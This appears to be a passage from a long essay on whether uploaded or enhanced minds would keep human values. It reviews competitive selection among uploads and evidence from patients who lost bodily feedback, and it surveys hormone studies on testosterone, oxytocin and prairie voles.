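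A pact could also prevent people from growing up. Few ten-year-olds would approve of everything they will care about at forty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people's goals shift constantly without surgery, and that they are usually pleased with the result. That is true, but an edit can produce the approval along with the new goal. The first section's test of whether a person endorses a new preference is therefore unreliable for anyone who can edit what they endorse. Asking them both before and after the edit would help, though they might refuse beforehand only because they had not yet understood something.

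### What competition does to people who refuse to edit

Ana might turn down every edit and still end up in a small minority. Sotala explains why with an experiment from 1967, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to multiply, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. By the figures in *Technology will destroy human nature*, 74 generations reduced the RNA from 4,500 bases to 220. (Spiegelman's own paper put the loss at 83%, which is less dramatic but makes the same point.)

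Sotala fears that much of what we value in people is like the protein coat. We tell stories, enjoy company and remain separate individuals under constraints that technology may remove. However, the RNA could do without most of its genes only because Spiegelman supplied everything else it needed. Uploads would have to provide for one another, and might still need honesty and some liking for company to work together.

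A small advantage in copying would be enough to change the population. Suppose that one upload in a thousand cares only about work, and that such uploads increase by 5% more than the others in each round of copying. For every upload of the ordinary kind, the number that care only about work is

(1/999) × 1.05ⁿ

which passes 1 after 142 rounds. If a round takes a week, they become the majority in less than three years.

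Bostrom describes two ways this could end. Uploads might pay specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions, until nobody conscious was left. Or they might stay conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because humour, love, sport and parenting no longer helped anyone to compete. Uploads who preferred to do things for themselves would gradually lose ground. Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, but he thinks an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its abilities more efficiently.

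He argues only that past progress does not rule out either outcome, not that either will happen. He proposes a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which he calls a singleton. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoyed life. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals. Sotala expected all such efforts to fail. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys uploading and enhancement among the proposed answers to dangerous AI, and the same pressures are a reason not to rely on them.

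Robin Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016) is more detailed and less bleak. He imagines employers making huge numbers of copies, mostly from about a thousand very productive people, until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. The copies, which he calls ems, work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Selection favours ems who are clever, conscientious and agreeable, and often married and religious. They still fall in love and have friends, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* adds that in virtual reality they never suffer hunger or intense pain. But Hanson expects them to care more than we do about honour, hierarchy and work, and less about leisure. Later changes might weaken their interest in art, sex or parenting, while the features that support social life would last longest.

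Hanson's ems stay this human because he assumes that brains are too complex to reorganise usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Yudkowsky's argument supports him, because if most upgrades break something, uploads who leave themselves alone may do best. But *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) points out that a firm with thousands of copies, which could tolerate many failures, could try an alteration on all of them, delete those that went mad, and copy the ones that worked better. Competitors might have to adopt an alteration that raised output, even if it might also change an upload's values.

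Hanson also assumed that uploads would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. AI has already gone well past that, and nobody has uploaded a human. Uploads would therefore have to compete with AI systems as well as with one another, and might be unable to earn a living however hard they worked. If they lived on savings or charity instead, productivity would no longer determine which of them copied themselves.

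Competition could even keep values from changing. Shulman describes groups of copies, or superorganisms, whose members agree to work for a short time and then be deleted and replaced from the same saved state, so no copy lives long enough to change its mind. A superorganism made from Ana could care about Ben for a thousand years exactly as she did on the day of the scan, but no copy of her would spend more than a day or so with him. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, disputes Shulman's assumption that sharing one set of values across a large system would take no more resources than having many. *Reason*'s reviewer also doubts that copies with identities of their own would accept deletion.

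In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that digital minds would face much stronger selection than people do today. He also argues that we should accept changes in their values about as large as those our own descendants would have made without digital minds. This is advice on how to feel about the change, which he assumes will happen.

Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that a mind in a competitive world most needs a consistent system of rewards aimed at survival. He warns that minds without a fixed purpose can turn to nihilism. If he is right, competition would weed out uploads who had edited themselves into indifference, and the rest would care about continuing to exist. Damasio and Jonas thought that organisms have this concern because they are alive, but here selection would produce it in software. The surviving uploads might have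 very few other values that we would recognise.

### Removing fear, pain or aggression on purpose

Some philosophers want people to change their drives because they think our present ones contribute to harm. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that evolution equipped us to care about small groups and the near future, which is dangerous now that a few people can kill millions. They favour research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Some feelings would still be better than others, but all would be pleasant, so a burnt hand would feel less good than usual instead of hurting.

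The homeostatic equation gives Pearce some support. Reward in that equation depends on the difference between two states, so if every state felt better by the same amount c,

(after + c) − (before + c) = after − before

and people would still learn to keep their hands out of the fire. Byrnes's account of sympathy suggests a difficulty, however. Ana recognises Ben's distress by what she has learned from her own. If her worst days became mildly pleasant and her brain relearned what such days felt like, she might come to read his misery as mild pleasure. That would do little harm if Ben had made the same change, but it could be cruel if he had not.

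Removing fear or aggression could also take away something people want to keep. Someone who never felt angry might not stand up to a bully, and someone who never felt afraid might not watch a child near a road. Persson and Savulescu could answer that they want to strengthen concern for others and would keep whatever protects it. But it may be hard to change one trait without changing another, as the trusting children with Williams syndrome suggest, and hormones that affect kindness also have many other effects.

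Moral enhancement does not have to lead to Gandhi's slope. A person who wants to be less cruel already endorses that change, and a safety pact could include a check on whether it worked. A long series of improvements would be riskier if each were approved only by the person the last one had produced. Competition might help or hinder someone who became less cruel. Hanson expects agreeable workers to do well, but an upload that shared its computing time with strangers would have less left for making copies of itself.

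### The four cases under competition

If this view is right, an upload with a simulated body might not keep that body for long. Simulated hunger and tiredness take up computing time and interrupt work, so an upload that switched them off could undercut one that did not. An upload's values should start out the same as the original person's and then depend mainly on how often it edited itself and what it had to do to survive. A rich upload that was legally protected from rivals and left its own brain alone might stay much the same for centuries.

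An obvious early edit would be to hold an upload's body signals constant. Shulman's short-lived copies come close to this, because each starts in the same rested, attentive state and ends before it tires. If values come from keeping a body alive, an upload with constant signals should grow apathetic. Under competition, apathetic uploads would earn nothing and make no copies, so most of the uploads still running would have found another source of motivation or been given one by their owners.

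Removing the signals altogether is a larger change to a brain whose parts are adapted to them. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this would also shift the upload's other motives, but it doesn't establish the direction of the shift, and the upload might not notice it.

An enhanced person would be less exposed to selection than a mind that can be copied, because she could reproduce only by having children, who take decades to grow up. But editing herself would be riskier, since she would have no backup to restore if an upgrade changed her values and no earlier copy of herself to point out the change.

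## Do people lose their motives when bodily feedback is lost?

If values come from keeping a body alive, Ana's upload should gradually stop caring about Ben once it receives no signals from a body, but it should go on caring if her brain holds her values. Nobody has lived without any bodily signals, but some illnesses and injuries cut off many of them. Researchers have tested how patients with these conditions make decisions and asked them what they feel.

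### Four decks of cards

Several of the studies use the Iowa Gambling Task. Damasio's group devised it to reproduce in the laboratory the ruinous choices of their patients with prefrontal damage. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, and tries to win as much money as possible. Nobody explains how the decks differ. In the original version, each card from two of the decks pays $100, but penalties take back $1,250 over every ten cards. Cards from the other two pay only $50, with penalties of $250 over every ten. Ten cards therefore bring, on average,

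risky deck: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

safe deck: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy people try all four decks and gradually learn to avoid the risky ones. The patients with frontal lobe damage keep going back to the risky decks and lose money.

The two groups also sweat differently. Emotion makes people sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the fingers can measure the change. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the frontal patients sweat in response to wins and losses, but they do not develop the response that healthy players show while considering a risky deck. This fits Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, in which a bodily reaction marks an option as bad. However, the brain damage could have caused the missing response and the bad choices separately. A better test would use people whose brains are intact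 but whose bodies do not react.

### When the heart no longer races

People with pure autonomic failure come close to losing bodily feedback. In this illness, which begins in middle age, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. A patient who gets a fright has no racing heart or sweating palms for the brain to sense.

Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave these patients the gambling task and tests of recognising emotions in faces, working out what other people were thinking and making sense of social situations. The patients did as well as healthy people on all of these. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on a person's own feelings. The difference was not specific to any one emotion, and the researchers wanted further tests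 before relying on it.

The illness may explain that one poor result in another way. *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure* (Heims, Martin and colleagues, 2006) found that some patients had trouble with memory, naming or arithmetic, probably because their low blood pressure left the brain short of blood. That makes the normal scores on the other tests more impressive.

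These results are strong evidence that people do not need a racing heart to learn which choices are bad, or to understand one another. They are weaker evidence about values, because a person can understand others well enough without caring about them, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes.

### Choices and feelings after a spinal injury

A complete injury to the spinal cord in the neck cuts off sensation from the trunk and legs, and much of it from the arms. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the gambling task to people with complete injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck. The patients did not differ significantly from similar healthy people in which decks they chose or how much they won, although North and O'Carroll had expected them to take more risks. However, they cite a 1998 conference abstract from Damasio's group, which reported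 that people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, chose too many risky cards.

Findings on what patients feel conflict more sharply. The best-known study is Hohmann's *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist, interviewed 25 men 2 to 17 years after their injuries and asked them to compare their feelings with those they remembered from before.

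| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Men with injuries higher in the spine, who had lost more feedback, tended to report larger losses. But sentimentality increased at every level of injury. By this Hohmann meant getting tearful at a goodbye, in church or at a touching film, and he suspected the cause was mild depression or a greater awareness of tender feelings.

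One of the men, injured near the top of his neck, was alone in bed when he dropped a cigarette where he could not reach it. He struggled until he had put it out, and found it odd that he had not felt afraid. He also said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another man still shouted about injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he described the feeling as "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann thought such outbursts were largely acting.

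*Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings* (Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues, 1991) repeated the study with 37 patients and a different method. Its questionnaires scored the mental side of an emotion, such as a sense of having lost control, separately from the bodily side, such as shaking hands. Twenty-three patients could recall comparable frights from before and after the injury. Their average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Among the 32 who could compare two episodes of anger, the mental score rose from 14.8 to 16.7, which could easily have been chance. The patients also rated changes in five emotions on 20 scales. The average rating pointed to stronger emotion on 18 of the scales for the whole group, and on 16 for the 14 patients with neck injuries.

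Bermond and colleagues think Hohmann's method produced his result. He asked each man for a particularly notable emotional experience from before the injury, but only for a comparable one from afterwards, so the earlier experience was more likely to be intense. He also did the interviews himself, knowing what he expected to find. But Hohmann had already reported that an able-bodied researcher interviewed some of the same men a few years earlier and found little change. The men told Hohmann that they had misled the earlier researcher because they did not want to seem odd.

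Neither method is very reliable. When Bermond's team explained at the end that many theories trace emotion to the body, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about their own emotions. Patients so easily swayed might have told either team roughly what it seemed to want. The group is also a weak test of Bermond's conclusion about losing bodily feeling, because on average the patients reported no loss of bodily fear. The comparison within the group is more useful. Patients with higher injuries reported less bodily fear, but no matching drop in mental fear.

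Bermond and colleagues point out that the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The man who was "thinking mad" was still angry, though he no longer shook. They mention anxiety research in which drugs that stimulate the body's stress response affected only the healthy volunteers who judged their fear by their bodily symptoms. Hohmann's men may have differed from Bermond's subjects mainly in how much importance they gave to a pounding heart.

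The man with the cigarette is better evidence about values than the averages are. He wanted to stay alive and acted on that wish without feeling afraid. Some of Hohmann's men also said sex now meant something to them only with a woman they cared about. One had cheated on both his previous wives and had no wish to cheat on his third. In the terms of the first section, these men had weaker drives, and nothing they said suggests they valued people less. But they were also older and disabled, and many had married since their injuries, any of which might change how a man talks about sex.

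A brain imaging study gives more reason for caution. In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006) scanned seven patients and seven healthy people while they looked at angry faces. One face came with a painful shock to the upper arm half the time. Everyone felt the shock and learned which face predicted it. The healthy people's hearts slowed briefly in response to the shock, and also when that face appeared without it. The patients' hearts slowed in response to the shock too, but in six of the seven they did not slow when the face appeared alone.

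The vagus nerve, which slows the heart, was evidently working, so the fault was probably in how the brain prepares the body for something bad. The patients also had less activity than healthy people in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in Damasio's patients, and more in areas that respond to pain. This is the best hint so far that a brain cut off from much of its body slowly changes. But the study had only seven patients, three of them with complete injuries, and stress or pain since the injury could have caused the same changes.

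A later study also found a difference in feeling. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) reports that people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes.

### Damage to the insula

Spinal patients lose bodily signals before they reach the brain, while other patients have lost the insula, where many of those signals arrive. Some neuroscientists thought the insula was the sole source of human feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this on a man after herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection, had destroyed his insula on both sides. They found all aspects of his feelings intact. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces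 part of an interview that Damasio presented with such a patient. When asked what he would say if his mind were somebody else's, the patient wanted to know when he had had the brain transplant.

Damasio and his co-authors concluded that feelings arise first in the brainstem, and that the cortex repeats them and connects them with imagination and decisions. The conclusion fits Damasio's wider view, because signals from the man's body still reached his brainstem through nerves and blood. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still experienced pain as unpleasant, although the damage extended to the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala.

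Smaller injuries in the same area can do more harm. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel and recognize pain but hardly react to it. Doctors have described about 30 patients, including six in a 1988 report, often with damage to part of the insula and the neighbouring cortex. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, found that damage to the insula can also make people less sensitive to others' emotions. That would fit Byrnes's proposal that Ana reads Ben's distress with the same model she uses for her own body.

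Brain damage is an imperfect guide to uploading, however, because a complete scan would copy the insula. These patients show which parts of the brain an engineer should be careful with, but they can't show what would happen if a complete brain had no body.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome have intact minds but cannot speak or move, though most can look up and down. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a survey of 65 of them, in which 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

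For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly three-quarters rated their quality of life the same or better at the end, and how disabled they had been at the start made no difference. Patients who had died could not answer, so the survivors may have been unusually resilient. In their literature review, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) also note that patients tend to rate their lives more highly than relatives and carers expect.

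The main thing locked-in patients lose is control of the body, not feeling in it, although writers on uploading sometimes treat them as minds without bodies. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain. So the surveys show that people can go on caring about others for years when they can move only their eyes. This counts against the view that values need a moving body, but much less against Damasio's view, which emphasises sensing the body.

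The surveys may also bear on circumstantial dependence. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports that 35.8% of healthy people would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. It suggests that many patients undergo a "response shift", in which serious illness changes what they consider important in life. If so, some of their values changed with their situation while their brains worked as before. The simpler explanation is that healthy people are bad at imagining the condition, and only those who experience it learn that they can still enjoy what they always cared about.

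### Does the body guide ordinary decisions?

The patients might manage only because they have found ways to compensate for the lost feedback. Another approach is to test whether bodily reactions guide decisions in healthy people.

Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, describes three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow, with dozens of participants. Players earned points each time they pumped up an on-screen balloon, but lost the points if it burst before they banked them. They sweated more after a burst, as Damasio would predict. But how much they were sweating did not predict whether they would pump again or bank the points. Sweat is only one bodily reaction, so the heart or gut might still have had some influence. Still, most of the support for somatic markers comes from one card game, and these studies were a fair attempt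 to find them in another task.

The card game may not require hunches either. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls cites work by Tiago Maia and James McClelland, who questioned healthy players more closely than Damasio's group had. The players' reports of which decks were better were at least as accurate as their choices. Rolls counts this against Damasio, and it does weaken the original evidence, but it also weakens the evidence from patients. If people can win by working out the odds, someone with autonomic failure could score well even if gut feelings are necessary where reasoning is harder, as in choosing a husband or a career.

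Rolls objects more generally that the brain must have worked out that a deck is bad before the body can react to it. He thinks it would be inefficient for the brain to pass this information through the heart and skin and then read it back, because bodily reactions are hard to measure and too similar to distinguish many emotions. In his view, the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the region damaged in Damasio's patients, evaluates the deck and influences behaviour directly.

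This is a good reason to doubt that the detour is necessary, but evolution does not always remove detours. In a giraffe, the branch of the vagus nerve that controls the larynx runs all the way down the neck and back up. A signal from the body could also give the brain new information, such as that the person is ill or exhausted, and Rolls accepts that changes in the organs can influence the brain.

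### What the patients still had

No patient in any of these studies lost all bodily feedback, which gives defenders of the body's role a strong reply. North and O'Carroll suggested this reply themselves, since their patients still received feedback through hormones and the vagus nerve, which does not pass through the spinal cord.

| Condition | What the patient loses | What the brain still receives | What an upload might do without, if it had the rest |
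|---|---|---|---|
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic reactions such as a racing heart | Touch, pain, signals from muscles, hormones | A simulated heart that reacts to events |
| Complete spinal injury in the neck | Most sensation below the neck | Vagus signals, hormones, sensation from the face | Simulated nerves from the trunk and limbs |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement | Sensation, including pain, and hormones | Limbs it can move |

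The last column depends heavily on its condition. People who lose one source of bodily feedback may keep their motives because other sources remain, and nobody has tested a person who had lost the vagus, the spinal cord and hormones together. All these patients still got hungry, and eating still relieved their hunger, so their rewards, as the homeostatic equation defines them, continued as before. The equation's prediction that an upload with frozen signals would grow apathetic therefore remains untested.

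This reply helps the view that values come from keeping a body alive, but it also narrows that view. Damasio now has to say that caring depends on whatever these patients still had, probably hormones and the more basic signals to the brainstem, rather than on feedback from the whole body. An engineer who accepted his view would simulate those first.

### Losses that came late

Heims and colleagues reply instead that their patients had lived with working bodies until middle age, and may have relied on habits and on Damasio's "as-if" body loop, which bypasses the body. Some reports from spinal patients fit this explanation. Bermond's patients described emotional feelings in parts of the body where they should have felt nothing.

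Barrett, who thinks the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, explains these patients' feelings similarly. In *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a note to one of her books, she writes that any impairment of their feelings is very subtle, and that the feelings rest mainly on predictions that the body no longer corrects. Scans suggest that the brain does detect the missing feedback. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) found unusual activity in these patients' brainstems whatever they were doing, and in the cingulate and parietal cortex depending on the task.

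Rolls thinks the as-if loop makes the hypothesis less secure. If the loop matters, he argues, a person should be unable to feel an emotion at something they see without activity in the brain areas that represent the body, and he thinks this is most unlikely. But he also cites a finding that patients with more damage to these areas report a greater loss of emotion. He suspects that the damage interrupted connections from the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, and nobody has yet ruled that out.

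Whoever is right, the reply supports uploading more than it supports uploading's critics, because an adult's upload would inherit the habits and predictions along with the loop. The upload might not need a very accurate body either, since Bermond and colleagues mention a 1966 experiment in which a false heartbeat played through a loudspeaker intensified people's feelings much as real arousal does.

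It is unclear how long predictions stay useful when nothing corrects them. Half of Hohmann's men had been injured for 11 years or more, and they still had friends, marriages and jobs. But feedback through their vagus nerves was still correcting some of the predictions, and Hohmann analysed his results by level of injury, not by time since injury. A better test would compare people who have had autonomic failure for two years with people who have had it for twenty. If the second group cared less about their families, and low blood pressure did not explain the difference, values would seem to need some continuing feedback from the body.

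So far, the evidence from these patients counts against the strongest form of sustaining dependence, in which people's motives fade soon after they lose bodily feedback. It doesn't count against acquiring dependence, in which people need a body to form their values, because all the patients formed theirs with working bodies. An uploaded adult is therefore more likely to keep human values than a newborn's brain run without a body is to develop them.

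To test whether people need bodily feedback to acquire their motives, researchers would need someone who had never had any. No such person is known, and a baby whose brain received nothing from its heart, lungs and gut would be unlikely to survive. The nearest cases lack only one kind of feedback. People with Möbius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, so they have never felt themselves smile, yet according to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* they experience emotions and recognise them in others normally. Byrnes pointed out that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can love. But as babies, both groups could still feel hunger and then relief, and other people fed and comforted them.

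## How much do hormones change what people want?

The patients in the previous section had lost much of their bodily feedback but not their hormones, which may have kept them caring about things. Nobody can test this by removing all of a person's hormones, because some are necessary for life. But doctors lower, raise or imitate single hormones in millions of people, and the results give some idea of which desires depend on hormones.

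### Lasting and passing effects

Early in life, hormones influence how the brain develops, and the effects remain after the hormone has gone. In adults, they mostly change how strongly existing circuits respond, and the effects wear off when hormone levels return to normal.

Charles Phoenix and colleagues drew this distinction in 1959 after experiments with guinea pigs. Females whose mothers had received testosterone during pregnancy grew up to mount other animals more than usual and seldom adopted the female mating posture, even when given female hormones. Testosterone given in adulthood had no such lasting effect.

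The closest human evidence comes from congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a genetic condition in which a fetus produces unusually high levels of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. Adriene Beltz and colleagues (2011) compared 46 girls and women who had the condition with 21 unaffected sisters. Those with the condition were more interested in occupations that involve things rather than people, especially if their androgen exposure had been high. Treatment after birth lowers the androgens, so exposure before birth seems to have a lasting effect, although parents may also treat these girls differently.

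A scan of an adult brain would capture lasting effects like these along with the person's other traits. Removing hormones afterwards could undo only the temporary effects.

Hormones might temporarily change a person's values rather than a drive or a mood. Most studies measure drives and moods, and very few have looked for a change in values.

### When testosterone falls

Most prostate cancers need testosterone to grow, so doctors often give drugs that stop the testicles from making it. Within weeks the level drops to about a tenth of normal or less.

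Many men lose interest in sex when treatment for prostate cancer lowers their testosterone. Arthur Potosky and colleagues (2001) surveyed 431 men who had taken testosterone-lowering drugs or had their testicles removed. About 30% recalled having no sexual interest before treatment, and about 60% reported none afterwards. Cancer and age could explain some of the change, but lowering testosterone also reduced desire in an experiment on healthy men. Joel Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) suppressed testosterone in 198 men aged 20 to 50, then gave them a placebo gel or one of four doses of testosterone for 16 weeks. Men on lower doses lost more sexual desire. In a second group of 202 men, the researchers also blocked the conversion of testosterone into oestradiol, and desire fell further. Some of testosterone's effect on desire therefore comes from the oestradiol that the body makes from it.

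Mood changes less reliably. Kevin Nead and colleagues (2017) combined 18 studies of about 169,000 men and found that those on hormone treatment were 41% more likely to become depressed. But most did not become depressed, and the studies were observational, so the treated men may also have been sicker.

Evidence about attachments is thinner. Lauren Walker and John Robinson, Canadian psychologists, interviewed couples in this position. Some gave up sex without much distress, some found new ways to have it, and some struggled. A man who works to keep a sexual relationship with his wife after losing his desire still holds the value that the desire used to serve. Interviews with a few couples cannot show how common this is. Still, if love for a partner depended on testosterone as directly as sexual desire does, doctors would surely have noticed many devoted husbands becoming indifferent to their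 wives.

### Adding testosterone for an afternoon

Other researchers have given volunteers extra testosterone and measured how they share money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how much to give away.

The early results conflicted. One trial found that testosterone made men offer less in the ultimatum game, and another found that it made women offer more. Trials that reported a significant effect had between 24 and 118 participants, according to *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025). For most of these trials, researchers had not registered a detailed analysis plan, so they had a good deal of freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

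Dreber and colleagues recruited 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45. Half took a nasal gel that raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, half took a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. After 30 minutes the men played the games for real money. The team included researchers who had reported links between testosterone and economic behaviour themselves, and it tested nine hypotheses based on earlier findings. None of the nine held up. These are five of them:

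| Behaviour | Expected effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | Higher | +$0.06 | −$0.09 to +$0.19 |
| Unfair offers rejected | More | +1.5 points | −2.6 to +5.6 |
| Gift in the dictator game, out of $10 | Lower | −$0.04 | −$0.30 to +$0.22 |
| Money entrusted to a stranger, out of $10 | Lower | +$0.08 | −$0.24 to +$0.39 |
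| Men choosing to compete for pay | More | +1.9 points | −4.1 to +7.9 |

The confidence intervals are narrow enough that even fairly small effects are unlikely. Unless something unusual happened in this trial, a man is about as generous during a surge of testosterone as he was an hour earlier.

A brief rise in a hormone may not have the same effects as years of exposure. Dreber and colleagues cite a trial that gave 200 menopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. It also found no effect on economic choices, though it could have missed a modest one. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* used hair samples, which reflect longer-term hormone levels, from about 1,000 young adults. It initially found slightly less trust in those with more testosterone in their hair, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed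 for body weight, hormonal contraception and other differences. Exposure in the womb or at puberty could still affect what people want, but an experiment that could settle the question would be unethical.

One recent trial reports something closer to a change in values. In *Testosterone Administration Induces a Red Shift in Democrats*, Alogaily, Zahedzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave testosterone or a placebo to 136 American men. Among weakly affiliated Democrats, testosterone reduced the strength of their party affiliation by 12% and made their feelings towards Republican presidential candidates 45% warmer. It had no effect on strong Democrats or on Republicans, weak or strong. With four political groups and two treatments, there were on average only 17 men in each combination, and in the studies that used games, results from groups this small often failed to replicate. Even if the effect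 is real, feeling warmer towards a candidate on one afternoon is much less than a change of political conviction. A better test would be to tell the men what they had taken and ask them again a month later.

### Gender-affirming treatment

Researchers can study the effects of hormones over years rather than hours by questioning transgender people before and after they start hormone treatment. Trans men take testosterone, and trans women usually take oestradiol with a drug that lowers or blocks testosterone.

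Mood often improves on testosterone. In Australia, Brendan Nolan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 64 adults to start testosterone immediately or after the usual three-month wait. Those who started immediately became less depressed and much less distressed about their gender. Colton Keo-Meier and colleagues (2015) gave 48 trans men a personality questionnaire that psychologists also use to detect mental illness. After three months of testosterone, their scores had moved closer to those of people without psychological problems. Neither study can separate testosterone's direct effect on the brain from relief at getting a treatment the person had wanted for years.

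Stephanie van Goozen and colleagues reported in 1995 that 35 trans men became more prone to aggression after three months of testosterone. But Justine Defreyne and colleagues (2019), who studied about 900 trans people at several European clinics, found no correlation between testosterone levels and how angry participants felt.

Sexual desire did change, but not always permanently. In a related study of more than 750 people, Defreyne's team found that desire fell in trans women during the first three months and rose in trans men. Three years later, the trans women's overall desire was higher than before treatment, even though they were still taking hormones that kept their testosterone low. Perhaps they had become more comfortable with their bodies or found partners who suited them.

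These studies measured distress, anger and desire, but did not test whether people still cared about the same friends, causes or principles. Clinicians would probably have noticed a large change, but they might have missed a subtle one.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone that triggers contractions in labour and the release of milk, and it also carries signals within the brain. It became famous in 2005, when Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that giving it to people as a nasal spray made them more trusting.

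Researchers tested oxytocin's effect on trust with a game that *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes. An investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent 17% more on average than those on placebo, and 45% of them sent everything they could, compared with 21% on placebo. Oxytocin had no such effect when investors faced a similar gamble without another person, so it seemed to affect trust rather than willingness to take risks. But each group had only 29 investors.

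By 2015, six studies had failed to reproduce the result, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. The original study's senior author then helped plan a much larger replication, with 677 participants, and registered the protocol in advance. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published it in 2020. They found no general effect on trust and concluded that the simple hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed". They saw a hint of an effect in people who are not very trusting, but it would need a separate trial to test it.

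Later studies have also failed to confirm other well-known findings about oxytocin. An early study reported that people given oxytocin trusted an experimenter more with an envelope that contained their confidential answers. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat this result. Both failed, even though Mikolajczak had led the original study, but they could still have missed a small effect. In another experiment, 30 people guessed emotions from photographs of eyes. They got about 27 out of 36 right after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo, but a later meta-analysis found no effect on this test.

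It is unclear how much of a nasal spray reaches the brain, so these failures show that the spray does little for trust, but not what a person's own oxytocin does. Experiments that remove the hormone's effects answer that question better, and the best ones so far are in voles.

### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which oxytocin mainly acts, stop adult voles from preferring their mates. For decades this seemed to prove that their bonds depended on oxytocin.

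Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each vole lived with a normal partner for a week and then chose between that partner and a stranger. The largest comparisons had about 20 to 27 animals per group. Males and females from all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, as normal voles do. They also cared for their pups, although mothers without the receptor raised fewer to weaning, and those pups weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk.

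The drug experiments may have given a different result because the drugs also blocked other receptors. But that doesn't easily explain why reducing the oxytocin receptor in one part of the brain, the nucleus accumbens, also disrupts bonding. Alternatively, voles that never had the receptor may have developed another way to bond. The most obvious candidate is vasopressin, a closely related hormone whose receptor also responds to oxytocin. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in either hormone, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

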